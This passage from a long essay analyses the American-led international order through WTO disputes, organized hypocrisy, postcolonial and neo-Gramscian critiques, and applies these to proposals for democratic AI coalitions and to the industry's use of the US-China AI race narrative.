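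This refutes the no-rules claim. A weaker form of the exemption claim still holds, because compliance depended on how much the winner could hurt the American economy. The European Union could threaten Florida's orange growers, while Antigua had about 90,000 people and bought very little from the United States. But the United States sometimes complied when small countries won. After Costa Rica won a case in 1997 over American limits on its underwear exports, the United States let the limits expire about a month later.

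The United States later disabled the WTO's system for settling trade disputes. The Appellate Body needed three judges to hear an appeal, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 the body could no longer take new appeals. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. American officials complained that the judges missed deadlines and invented obligations that no government had accepted, and some other members partly agreed. But without a working Appellate Body, a country that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The United States did this after WTO panels ruled in December 2022 against the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2018.

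The United States accepted a compulsory trade court when it had no equal, and crippled it after China had become a serious competitor. Ikenberry's theory explains the acceptance well but the reversal poorly, since on his account a declining hegemon should value its rules more. Realists can explain the reversal as a hegemon withdrawing from an arrangement that no longer served its interests. They can also partly explain the acceptance, because in the same negotiations the United States won the protection for patents and copyrights that its companies wanted, but they still have to explain why it accepted judges it could not overrule.

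### Did the rules hold only in the West?

Ikenberry comes close to accepting this for the Cold War, since he describes an order that began inside the Western camp and spread after 1991. Consistent with that account, the United States sponsored invasions and rebellions in Latin America and Asia but never against a NATO member.

Trade rules, however, also reached beyond the alliances. India and Czechoslovakia were founding members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. Inside the alliances, the United States often got around these rules. Porter reports that Ronald Reagan doubled the share of imports subject to restrictions, partly through "voluntary" limits that foreign exporters accepted under pressure.

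Porter's best example of coercion inside the West is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalized the canal. The American Sixth Fleet harassed British ships, and Dwight Eisenhower refused to support the pound until Britain accepted a ceasefire. The United States treated an ally roughly, but it also held Britain and France to the United Nations Charter's ban on aggression, on behalf of a country outside the Western bloc. Eisenhower had Cold War reasons, but Egypt still benefited. The ban did much less for Tibet or East Timor, where no great power wanted to enforce it.

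### Why hypocrisy can help a hegemon and hurt it

In *Sovereignty*, Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford, uses the term organized hypocrisy for "the presence of longstanding norms that are frequently violated". States keep proclaiming these norms and breaking them because rulers want above all to stay in power, and no authority above them enforces the rules or decides between rules that conflict. His later chapter, *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011), distinguishes between governments deciding by what is proper for a state like theirs and deciding by what an action will bring. Governments usually speak in terms of what is proper, but often act on the expected consequences when the two conflict.

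The rules can last despite this because governments still want the protection they offer. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court reasoned that a state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception to a rule confirms the rule. The United States had claimed self-defence rather than a general right to arm rebels.

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2008), Martha Finnemore argues that a unipole, a state with no equal, gets little lasting use from its power unless others accept that power as legitimate. Because only they can grant legitimacy, it has to share some influence with them, usually through institutions that then develop rules and habits it cannot fully control. Hypocrisy lets it protect an interest by quietly making an exception to a principle it praises, without giving up the principle that keeps others on its side. If it does this too often, others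 stop believing that it has any right to lead. Good Authority's *Unipolarity is what states make of it* draws out a point that helps Kagan. If material power alone does not determine how a unipole behaves, a world under a modern Sweden would look very different from one under a Nazi Germany.

Farrell (2013), in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, reprints an article he wrote with Finnemore on why other governments put up with American double standards, such as preaching against the spread of nuclear weapons while tacitly accepting Israel's. Those governments benefited from the order, feared retaliation, and worried that open criticism would make Washington more selfish. Farrell and Finnemore predicted that leaks like Edward Snowden's, which documented American spying and hacking, would make such hypocrisy much harder to sustain. They thought the leaks had already ended Washington's campaign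 to shame China over hacking.

That was premature, because in May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and in 2015 Xi Jinping agreed not to support the theft of commercial secrets. Farrell and Finnemore also suggested that the United States might have to start acting on the principles it professed. The first reader to comment on Farrell's post replied that it might instead start openly advocating what it already did. Five years later, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore complained that Donald Trump was too crude to be a useful hypocrite.

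Some analysts doubt that hypocrisy matters this much. War on the Rocks (2024) examined governments that cited American double standards when they declined to join Washington in supporting Ukraine, and found little evidence that anger over hypocrisy decided their policy or outweighed their material interests. This is a good reason not to take speeches at face value. But Finnemore's argument doesn't depend on hypocrisy being decisive, since complaints about it can make cooperation harder to secure without being the main reason for refusal.

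In *The World Will Come to Miss Western Hypocrisy*, Matias Spektor (2026) argues that the gap between American words and conduct gave weaker states leverage. When the United States claimed to follow rules, Brazil could take it to court over cotton, and lawyers and allies could press it to narrow its drone strikes. Spektor thinks this leverage disappears when a government stops claiming to act on principle. In 2025 Trump put heavy tariffs on Brazil because its courts were prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro. Spektor writes that Brazil responded with pressure, such as closer trade with China and hints about its rare earths, rather than appealing to trade rules. Brazil did file a WTO complaint that August, but without a working Appellate Body the United States could block any ruling by appealing. That helps Spektor's argument, because Brazil could still cite the rules but no longer had a court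 that could hold the United States to them.

He exaggerates how far the justifications have disappeared. He says Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court in February 2025 without contesting its authority, but in the order Trump argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel. When Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement, he complained about a bad deal, but he also warned of a nuclear arms race in the Middle East.

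Liberals answer that the order never depended wholly on American sincerity. In *Liberal World* (2018), Deudney and Ikenberry point out that states still mostly deal with one another through established institutions, with some notable exceptions, and they expect countries that depend on each other to keep needing rules. Much everyday cooperation, from civil aviation to postal services, supports their view. But those rules seldom stop a powerful state from doing something it badly wants to do, which is the kind of restraint an AI hegemon would need.

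### Carney at Davos

On 20 January 2026 the Canadian prime minister told the World Economic Forum much of what the critics had been saying. Carney (2026) said in *Davos 2026* that countries like Canada had known the story of the rules-based order was "partially false". They knew that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, that governments enforced trade rules unevenly, and that international law applied more or less strictly depending on who the accused and the victim were. He said Canada went along because the fiction was useful, and American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and ways to settle disputes.

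In an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, a greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his window to avoid trouble. Mark Carney compared Canada's conduct to the greengrocer's and said it was time to take the sign down, because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, report that the speech received a standing ovation but did not impress Trump. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called it the best account a Western head of government had so far given of how middle powers could cope, though, as its title suggests, it also found the speech wanting.

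Carney's speech is an admission by a government that had gained from the order and had little reason to belittle it while it worked. But he was also answering a president who had threatened Canada with tariffs and talked of making it the 51st state, so he had his own reasons for breaking with Washington. He described rules that were applied unequally but brought real benefits, which supports the exemption claim and contradicts the claim that there were no rules.

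His remedy was for middle powers to act together. He argued that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and competes with others to be the most accommodating. He wanted different coalitions for different problems, and mentioned new partnerships with the European Union and China. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies, most of them American.

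Amodei also wants democracies to cooperate on AI, but in order to keep a large lead, whereas Carney wants cooperation that makes Canada less dependent on whoever leads. Carney had just told the same audience that hegemons "cannot continually monetize their relationships", because their allies will diversify. An American government could, for example, try to monetize allies' access to American chips.

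## Postcolonial objections: who makes the rules and who is bound by them

Mark Carney complained that the strongest states applied the rules unevenly. Postcolonial critics, who study how colonial rule shaped institutions that outlived it, object that most of the people living under the rules had no part in writing them. When the United Nations began in 1945, only four of its 51 members were African, and one of those was South Africa, where a white minority governed. These critics would still object if the United States had compensated Nicaragua, settled with Antigua and let the International Criminal Court try its soldiers, because complying with the rules would not have given anyone else a say in writing them.

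The postcolonial objection can apply even to a rule that is enforced consistently, such as the voting rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members have votes roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, and the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes. The United States has a little over 16 percent, so it can block any of these decisions alone.

Even an AI coalition that always obeyed its own rules would be open to the same objection if those rules also governed outsiders. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance. Seven countries, all rich, belonged to every one of them, and 118 belonged to none.

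### The standard of civilization

Anghie (2005), in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, argues that lawyers shaped the idea of sovereignty largely while working out what Europeans could lawfully do to everyone else. Sovereignty here means that each state is supreme on its own territory and legally equal to the others. In the usual history, by contrast, European states settled this principle among themselves and the rest of the world joined later.

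His earliest example is Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who defended the native peoples of the Americas against writers who called them animals. Vitoria said that they could reason, so natural law bound them as it bound Spaniards. But natural law, as he understood it, let anyone travel and trade peacefully in another country. He concluded that a people who kept the Spaniards out were committing an act of war, and that Spain could fight back and conquer them. The rule was formally equal, since it also allowed the Americans to travel and trade in Spain.

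By the nineteenth century the test was whether a society was "civilized". Anghie (2006), in *The Evolution of International Law*, quotes the Cambridge lawyer John Westlake, who asked in 1894 whether the natives could provide a government under which Europeans could live as they did at home. Siam kept its independence but had to let foreigners there live under their own countries' laws. European lawyers denied that African chiefs had the legal standing to object to conquest, but recognized their standing to sign away their land. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody codified the criteria, and in practice they followed the forms of government that prevailed in Europe.

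A country could meet the standard without gaining equal authority over the rules. Japan rebuilt its institutions to meet it, and in 1899 it got rid of the foreign courts on its soil. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed that the covenant of the new League of Nations endorse the equality of nations. Eleven of the 17 delegates present voted in favour, but Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the proposal needed unanimity.

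Anghie uses the term "dynamic of difference" for a recurring pattern in which powerful states declare their own practices universal, find that others fall short, and claim the authority to close the gap. He sees it in the League of Nations mandates, under which Britain and France governed former Ottoman and German territories, supposedly to prepare them for self-rule. A British official wanted Iraq to have Arab institutions "which we can safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves". He also sees the pattern in the later demands of the IMF and World Bank for "good governance".

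Amodei's proposal of June 2026 partly shares this structure, because countries could join his coalition once they met its standards. The differences are large, since his standards are not racial and failing to meet them would not license anyone to invade, but the founders would still set the standards and decide which countries met them.

Anghie's pattern is so broad that almost any attempt to change another country fits it, including attempts that its inhabitants want. Nauru is a partial counterexample. Australia had administered the Pacific island for itself, Britain and New Zealand, and had stripped it for phosphate. Anghie worked for an inquiry into Nauru as a young researcher. Nauru took Australia to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and Australia settled four years later for A$107 million. International law had allowed the mining, but it also helped Nauru obtain compensation.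 Anghie does not want poorer states to abandon international law, since that would leave it to the powerful. He also acknowledges that postcolonial governments have brutalized their own minorities, who sometimes had no protection except human rights law.

### Sovereign on paper

Anticolonial leaders wanted more than legal independence. In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Getachew (2019) studies Black English-speaking leaders and thinkers, among them Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica. In her account, they meant to remake the international order so that no state could dominate another. They believed that a new state's domestic politics would otherwise always be vulnerable to outside pressure.

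They had reason to doubt that membership was enough. Ethiopia joined the League in 1923 on terms that, as Getachew describes them, gave it heavy obligations and few rights. One of its obligations was to suppress slavery. When Italy prepared to invade in 1935, it told the League that Ethiopia had failed in its duties and did not deserve equal membership.

Under what Nkrumah called neocolonialism, a former colony is independent in law, but outsiders can direct its policy because its economy depends on them. He and Eric Williams of Trinidad hoped that federations would give small states larger markets and more influence, and they took the United States as their model. Critics who preferred stronger national governments defeated both plans.

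Amitav Acharya, an Indian-born scholar of international relations, argues in *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the liberal order was never global. For most of the Cold War it left out China, India and much of the rest of Asia and Africa, and many of the wars during what Western writers call a long peace were fought in these regions. He expects the liberal order to be followed by a "multiplex" world, in which no single state is in charge. The term comes from the multiplex cinema, which shows several films by different makers at once.

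Acharya gives weaker states more credit for writing international rules than Anghie does. Latin American governments adopted a declaration of human rights in the spring of 1948, some months before the United Nations did. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the United Nations text. Governments in Asia also reworked imported norms to fit local practice. If Acharya is right, the charge that the West wrote the rules is too simple, at least for human rights and non-intervention. The charge fits the rules on money and investment much better, which the new states next tried to change.

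### The New International Economic Order

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and by the early 1970s former colonies and other developing countries held a large majority. In May 1974 the Assembly declared a New International Economic Order. Gilman (2015), in *The New International Economic Order*, lists what its supporters wanted: full control over their natural resources, the right to form producers' cartels, regulation of multinational companies, technology transfer without conditions, trade preferences they would not have to reciprocate, and the cancellation of some debts. The economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer had argued that raw materials tend to lose value relative to manufactured goods, so countries that exported copper or cocoa would fall further behind unless governments managed trade. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had just shown that producers could succeed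 in raising prices.

That December the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it.

The United States had asked for a committee vote on each article of the charter, and *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975) records its votes. It supported the articles giving every state the right to take part fully in world economic decisions and the right to benefit from advances in science and technology. It opposed the article on foreign investment, which let a government nationalize a foreign company and have its own courts settle the compensation. That objection was reasonable, since no investor wants the other party to a dispute as judge. But Senator Charles Percy, explaining the American vote, also said that the charter was meaningless without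 the countries "whose numbers may be small but whose significance" in the world economy was not. By that reasoning, economic weight gave a few countries a veto over what 120 had agreed.

Anghie points out an inconsistency in the Western legal position. Western governments said the new rules could not bind them, because a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. But they also said the old investment rules bound the new states, which had never agreed to them, because accepting existing law was a condition of becoming a state.

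American officials disagreed about tactics. The Economic Policy Board advised President Gerald Ford to state his disagreement in principle and not to make large promises that the United States did not intend to keep. Henry Kissinger thought it "suicide to defend the existing system". In the spring of 1975, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Treasury officials that he wanted to split the developing countries at the next United Nations session and was willing to "give them something on rhetoric" to do it.

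Three weeks after the vote on the charter, developing countries also got a more concrete benefit when Ford signed a trade act that lowered American tariffs on their goods. Congress had excluded members of OPEC, which Ford said he regretted. Congress thus decided which developing countries deserved better access to the American market.

The movement faded quickly. High oil prices badly hurt many of the oil-importing countries whose votes the movement needed. Under Manley, Jamaica ran short of foreign currency and in 1977 accepted an IMF programme that included a 30 percent devaluation and deep cuts in public spending. At the 1981 Cancún summit, Ronald Reagan refused to discuss changing how the world economy was governed. Gilman argues that the movement's failure was not inevitable, and blames a deliberate Northern strategy along with the South's own choices.

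He also reports, in support of the other side, that the advanced economies' share of world output fell from 80 percent in 1974 to 57 percent in 2009. Some poorer countries, above all in Asia, grew enormously under rules they had largely not written. Their growth suggests that a country can prosper without much say in the rules, though it does not answer the complaint about who has the authority to make them.

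### Digital colonialism

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applies these ideas to AI by looking for colonial patterns in the field. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its better-known campaigns in the West. The paper proposes that researchers examine the assumptions in their technical work, learn from the people it affects, and help build political communities that can contest it. These proposals are mostly advice to researchers and leave open who should own AI systems.

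Michael Kwet's 2019 article *Digital colonialism* examines South Africa and is mainly about ownership. He compares American technology to colonial railways, which ran from the mines to the ports because that suited the people who built them. American companies similarly design the software, own much of the hardware and carry the data, so they decide what South Africans can do with the technology. He proposes free software and networks that their users control.

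For *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the reporter Karen Hao interviewed Kenyan workers whom a contractor paid less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could filter out such material. She argues that AI companies resemble empires in taking other people's data, relying on cheap labour and dominating research. She says each also claims to be the good empire that must grow strong enough to stop an evil one, which is close to the argument for a democratic lead. The book's numbers need some care, since a mistake over units made its figure for the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile far too high. Hao corrected the figure.

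Rachel Adams (2026), in *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It*, argues that AI companies have profited from a lack of rules. They can train models where data protection is weak and send the worst work to countries with the least protection for workers. A poor country that sets its own standards risks losing investment. Adams wants global rules that allow for local priorities, and she warns that middle powers such as Canada do not speak for the poorest states.

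The distribution of computing power is one measurable part of these arguments. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford counted where the big public cloud companies keep the chips used for AI. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes their categories as a "Compute North" that can develop advanced AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The New York Times reported from their data in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres with these chips, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organizations used for AI. The count excludes private and government machines and predates newer centres, so it probably understates how many countries have some capacity.

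A country does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) estimated that, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 48 percent by investment value. The US government can give orders to those companies wherever their data centres are.

### A gift that can be withdrawn

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with such a position even when nobody abuses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at his own discretion. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he acts only with his master's permission. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if they share control over it. Pettit later applied the idea to relations between states.

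The complaints about authorship and dependence both object to someone else holding a power that those subject to it cannot control. They therefore differ from the commitment problem. A leader that could stop sharing its AI whenever it liked would still dominate other countries, even if they fully believe it will keep sharing.

Suppose a leader gives a country AI services worth 60 a year, and the best substitute is worth 20. The leader could demand concessions worth up to 40 before the country would do better to walk away. If the leader became more generous and doubled the value of the services to 120, that limit would rise to 100, so the country's dependence would more than double. If the leader instead kept the services at 60 and helped the country build a substitute worth 50, the limit would fall to 10. The figures are invented, but they show how greater generosity can make a country less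 independent.

PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad, is probably the best real example of a generous gift. George W. Bush started it in 2003, and it is estimated to have saved more than 25 million lives. In January 2025 Donald Trump froze foreign aid, and clinics closed within days. A waiver soon restored some treatment, but services remained disrupted. South Africa, which paid for most of its own HIV programme, could keep supplying drugs to most patients. Mozambique, where donors paid for most of the programme, was far more exposed. The patients had done nothing to provoke the freeze and could not vote in American elections.

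Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply to Pettit that power matters only so far as its holder is likely to use it. If the chance of withdrawal is one in a thousand, the receiver has lost very little. Pettit answers that dependent people change their behaviour anyway, flattering the powerful and keeping quiet. Yemen's vote in the Security Council in November 1990 against authorizing war with Iraq shows why. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this was "the most expensive 'no' vote you ever cast". Washington then cut most of its aid to Yemen, and other governments learned the risk of opposing it without losing aid themselves.

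For AI, the test is what a receiving country would have left if the leader changed its mind. It would have nothing if it could only reach a model through an American company's servers, but a good deal if it had chips on its own soil, published model weights and trained engineers. A treaty with an independent court would also help, if the leader obeyed the court. Almost no country can be fully self-sufficient, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats control over AI as a matter of degree, from domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Pettit's standard allows some dependence, because states that need one another can hold each other in check.

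### Where the objection overreaches

Colonial powers conquered territory, forced people to work and killed many who resisted. A company that sells cloud storage to Kenya does none of this, and Kenya's parliament can regulate it. Some scholars sympathetic to the postcolonial cause dislike the comparison with colonialism for this reason. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), insist that decolonization means giving back land. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò complains that calling everything colonial denies Africans credit for their own choices. Germany also relies on American cloud providers, and few people would call it a colony. This objection does not defeat the argument from domination, which applies to both countries, though Germany has more ways to resist.

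Many poorer governments also seem to want access more than a vote. Malaysia supported the charter's disputed clause on nationalization in committee, then told the United Nations that it was courting foreign investors and had signed agreements to guarantee their investments. Dozens of developing countries later signed treaties giving investors the protection that the charter had denied them. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman explained in 1998 how countries could sincerely take both positions. Poorer countries gained as a group by holding out for better terms, but each could draw investment away from the others by offering investors more. Signing therefore shows what a country wants when it bargains alone, which may differ from the rules it would choose if it bargained jointly with others. The same competition could lead countries to accept an AI leader's conditions one by one.

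Many of the 120 governments that voted for the charter were dictatorships, and critics at the time said it would move money from the poor in rich countries to the rich in poor ones. Giving a ruler a say in the rules gives his subjects no control over them, and Pettit's argument also applies to the ruler's power over his subjects.

A country that turns to Chinese technology to escape American control may come to depend on China in the same way. China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Chinese companies supplied its computer systems. In 2018 Le Monde reported that the building's servers had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Published Chinese models are a partial exception, because a country that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Beijing decides. But it still needs chips, and most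 countries in the Compute Desert would have to rent those from an American or Chinese company.

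## Hegemony as consent, and the language of democratic AI

Dozens of developing countries voluntarily signed investment treaties that contradicted the charter they had voted for. Kagan and Ikenberry treat such willing acceptance as a good sign about the dominant state. Antonio Gramsci, who led the Italian Communist Party in the 1920s, thought ruling groups normally rule through acceptance. If he was right, acceptance is much weaker evidence that they rule well.

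Mussolini's police arrested Gramsci in 1926. In his prison notebooks he asked why workers in Western Europe had not followed the Russian revolution. He answered that schools, churches, newspapers and political parties there had persuaded most people that what was good for the leading class was good for the country, so that class did not have to rely mainly on the police and the army. Gramsci called this hegemony, and he thought the leading class kept force in reserve for people who were not persuaded.

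Gramsci thought a leading group has to take account of what others want and make real sacrifices for them, such as higher wages, so their consent is not simply the result of being fooled. But in his view the group never gives up what its position depends on, which for an owning class is control of the economy.

A historic bloc is an alliance that a leading group holds together through shared ideas as well as shared interests. The large American manufacturers, the main trade unions and the federal government formed something like one after 1945. In 1950 General Motors agreed to give car workers pensions and to raise their wages with prices and productivity. Their union accepted a five-year contract and left the running of the factories to management. Union leaders also supported American policy in the Cold War, and their federation expelled communist-led unions.

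### From the factory to the world

Robert Cox, a Canadian who had spent about 25 years at the International Labour Organization, applied these ideas to world politics. In *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981) he wrote that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose", and argued that a world order is stable only when military and economic power, ideas and institutions support one another. A state can dominate without being hegemonic in this sense if others obey it but see no benefit to themselves in the order.

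Cox's *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983) argues that a national hegemony spreads when a leading class that has won consent at home carries its ways of producing and thinking abroad, and groups in other countries adopt them. International organizations help by writing rules that favor this expansion, making those rules look natural, recruiting talented people from poorer countries, and absorbing ideas that might threaten the hegemony.

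The last two are forms of co-optation, or neutralizing opposition by absorbing it. Cox's example is "self-reliance", which critics of the world economy first used to mean a development path that poor countries would choose for themselves. International agencies then adopted the term for do-it-yourself welfare projects, which threatened nobody. Cox dated American hegemony only from 1945 to about 1965. The United States remained the strongest country afterwards, but he thought others accepted its leadership less readily.

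Stephen Gill studied the Trilateral Commission as a place where elites reach agreement. David Rockefeller founded this private body in 1973 for business leaders, politicians and scholars from North America, Western Europe and Japan. In *American Hegemony and the Trilateral Commission* (1990), which draws on interviews with members, Gill concluded that the leading group was becoming international. He later used the term "new constitutionalism" for treaties and independent central banks that put economic policy beyond the reach of future majorities. Gill noticed that the institutions Ikenberry admires for constraining the strong state can also constrain voters.

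Inderjeet Parmar's *The US-led liberal order* (2018) replies directly to Ikenberry. Parmar describes the order as a class-based and racialized hegemony, in which American elites assumed that Western nations were fit to lead and admitted foreign elites on terms that did little for most people. One of his cases is South Korea, where the American occupation after 1945 broke up local people's committees and relied on Koreans who had served the Japanese colonial state. Another is China after 1978, which was brought into the order largely through its officials, economists and business leaders. South Korea's later wealth and democracy complicate his argument, although Koreans won their democracy by protesting against a dictatorship that Washington had supported.

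Ikenberry and the neo-Gramscians therefore agree that many countries accepted American leadership, but they disagree about how free the choice was. In March 1948, a month before an Italian election, Secretary of State George Marshall warned that Italy could expect no more American aid if the communists won. The Christian Democrats beat them with 48 percent of the vote. Italians voted by secret ballot, and the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia that February had given them good reason to fear the communists, so Ikenberry could fairly call the result consent. Cox could reply that a hungry country was choosing under a threat. The two descriptions are more compatible than either side tends to admit, since most Christian Democratic voters would probably have voted the same way without the threat, though Marshall evidently thought it would sway some.

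### Who decides what is democratic?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked in the Washington Post in July 2024 who would control the future of AI. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread its benefits or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement their power, and that "there is no third option". In May 2025 his company launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres. The table compares their terms with those of the two coalition proposals of 2026.

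| Proposal | On offer | Withheld from outsiders | Who defines "democratic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | Money from a fund to expand a country's computing capacity, and a role in setting norms | The fund, unless they commit to "democratic AI protocols"; perhaps some chips, data and code | Altman leaves this open, within a coalition that the United States leads |
| OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 | Local data centres, a customized ChatGPT for citizens, and a start-up fund | Partnership, which OpenAI coordinates with the American government | OpenAI |
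| Anthropic, May 2026 | American chips and models, for countries outside China's reach | From China: advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and its servicing, rented computing abroad, and American models | Elected governments, while every leading laboratory is American |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Chips, intelligence, mutual defence, and faster approval of medicines | From adversaries: chips and the equipment to make them | The founding members, using standards that Amodei outlines |

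Altman's wording leaves out several possibilities, such as joint control through the United Nations or a group of middle powers with their own systems. Gramsci would have recognized this omission, since a leading group has largely won the argument once its plan looks like the only decent one. Altman did call for dialogue with China and a role for the Global South. His fund would address the complaint that poorer countries lack computing power, but not that others write the rules. A neo-Gramscian would compare this to what happened to "self-reliance", though a government that badly needs the computers might reasonably not care about that objection.

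OpenAI's definition of democratic AI has three parts: people can choose how they use AI, governments cannot use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. The definition does not include elections. About two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers govern and political parties are illegal. G42, the Emirati company building the site, had earlier promised under American pressure to phase out Chinese hardware. "Democratic" seems to mean little here beyond being on the American side. OpenAI could reply that Emiratis are better off with its system than with one built to Chinese censorship rules. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that the system is democratic.

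Partner governments also pay into Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and the company described these payments as an investment in continued American leadership. These governments therefore help to finance the American lead that makes the arrangement hard to refuse.

Anthropic raises Cox's question almost in his own words. It argues that the political system that produces the best AI will help determine "whose interests it ultimately serves", so it wants democracies to write the rules. The paper also recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" so that Chinese suppliers cannot gain a foothold abroad. This resembles Gill's new constitutionalism, because the choice would already have been made for any government that later wanted a different supplier.

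Amodei's standards are the most demanding of the four. Members of his coalition would need safeguards like those he recommends for Americans, including his limit on government purchases of commercial data. He says American law still allows such purchases for surveillance, so the United States would not yet qualify. This counts against reading his proposal as merely a cover for American power, though he does not say who would tell the United States that it had failed to meet the standards.

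### How companies used the race with China

If the language of democratic leadership presents a private interest as a general one, companies can be expected to use it most where it helps them. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines this by tracing how technology companies since 2017 have invoked a race with China in advertisements, policy papers and testimony to Congress, and which policies they wanted at the time. Liu describes the results in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

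Technology firms have cited competition with China in arguments about many kinds of policy. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same years. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data centre construction, more government purchases and looser copyright rules.

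According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in favour of export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025) links the recent move away from controls to American technology companies that had earned all they could from the controls and were looking for customers abroad.

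Senate hearings offer similar evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, identifies what it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Altman supported this idea partly by talking about small businesses, although the largest companies often buy small AI firms or hire away their founders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes another hearing, from May 2025, at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Both parties had already accepted the race, so OpenAI only had to discuss how to run it.

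The study is limited as evidence of influence because examples of companies using the argument cannot show how often they lobbied without it, or whether it changed the outcome. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he mainly objected that it covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. She discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where she works. She also lists the foundation among those that seem to have shaped Joe Biden's policy towards China, because it funded two of the think tanks involved and a programme that placed AI specialists in government.

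Other researchers give officials a larger role. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed earlier writing on the subject and found that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the framing because they saw AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had earlier traced the loudest voices to both the technology industry and the defence establishment. Liu's own chronology begins with a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which would have alarmed the Pentagon regardless of what Silicon Valley wanted.

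Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He called the race for global dominance a fiction in important respects, and argued that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. The US government has not always acted as though it believed in a race for dominance either. Rendall and colleagues note that it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

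### What would count against the theory?

Biden's export controls of October 2022 are a difficult case for anyone who thinks companies dictate policy. Nvidia lost business in one of its largest markets because of them. Liu's article traces the controls to officials and researchers, several of whom worried about AGI, rather than to companies that stood to gain. A neo-Gramscian can answer that a government sometimes hurts one company to protect the leading group as a whole. This may be right, but if a theorist can always give that answer, no government decision would count as evidence against the theory.

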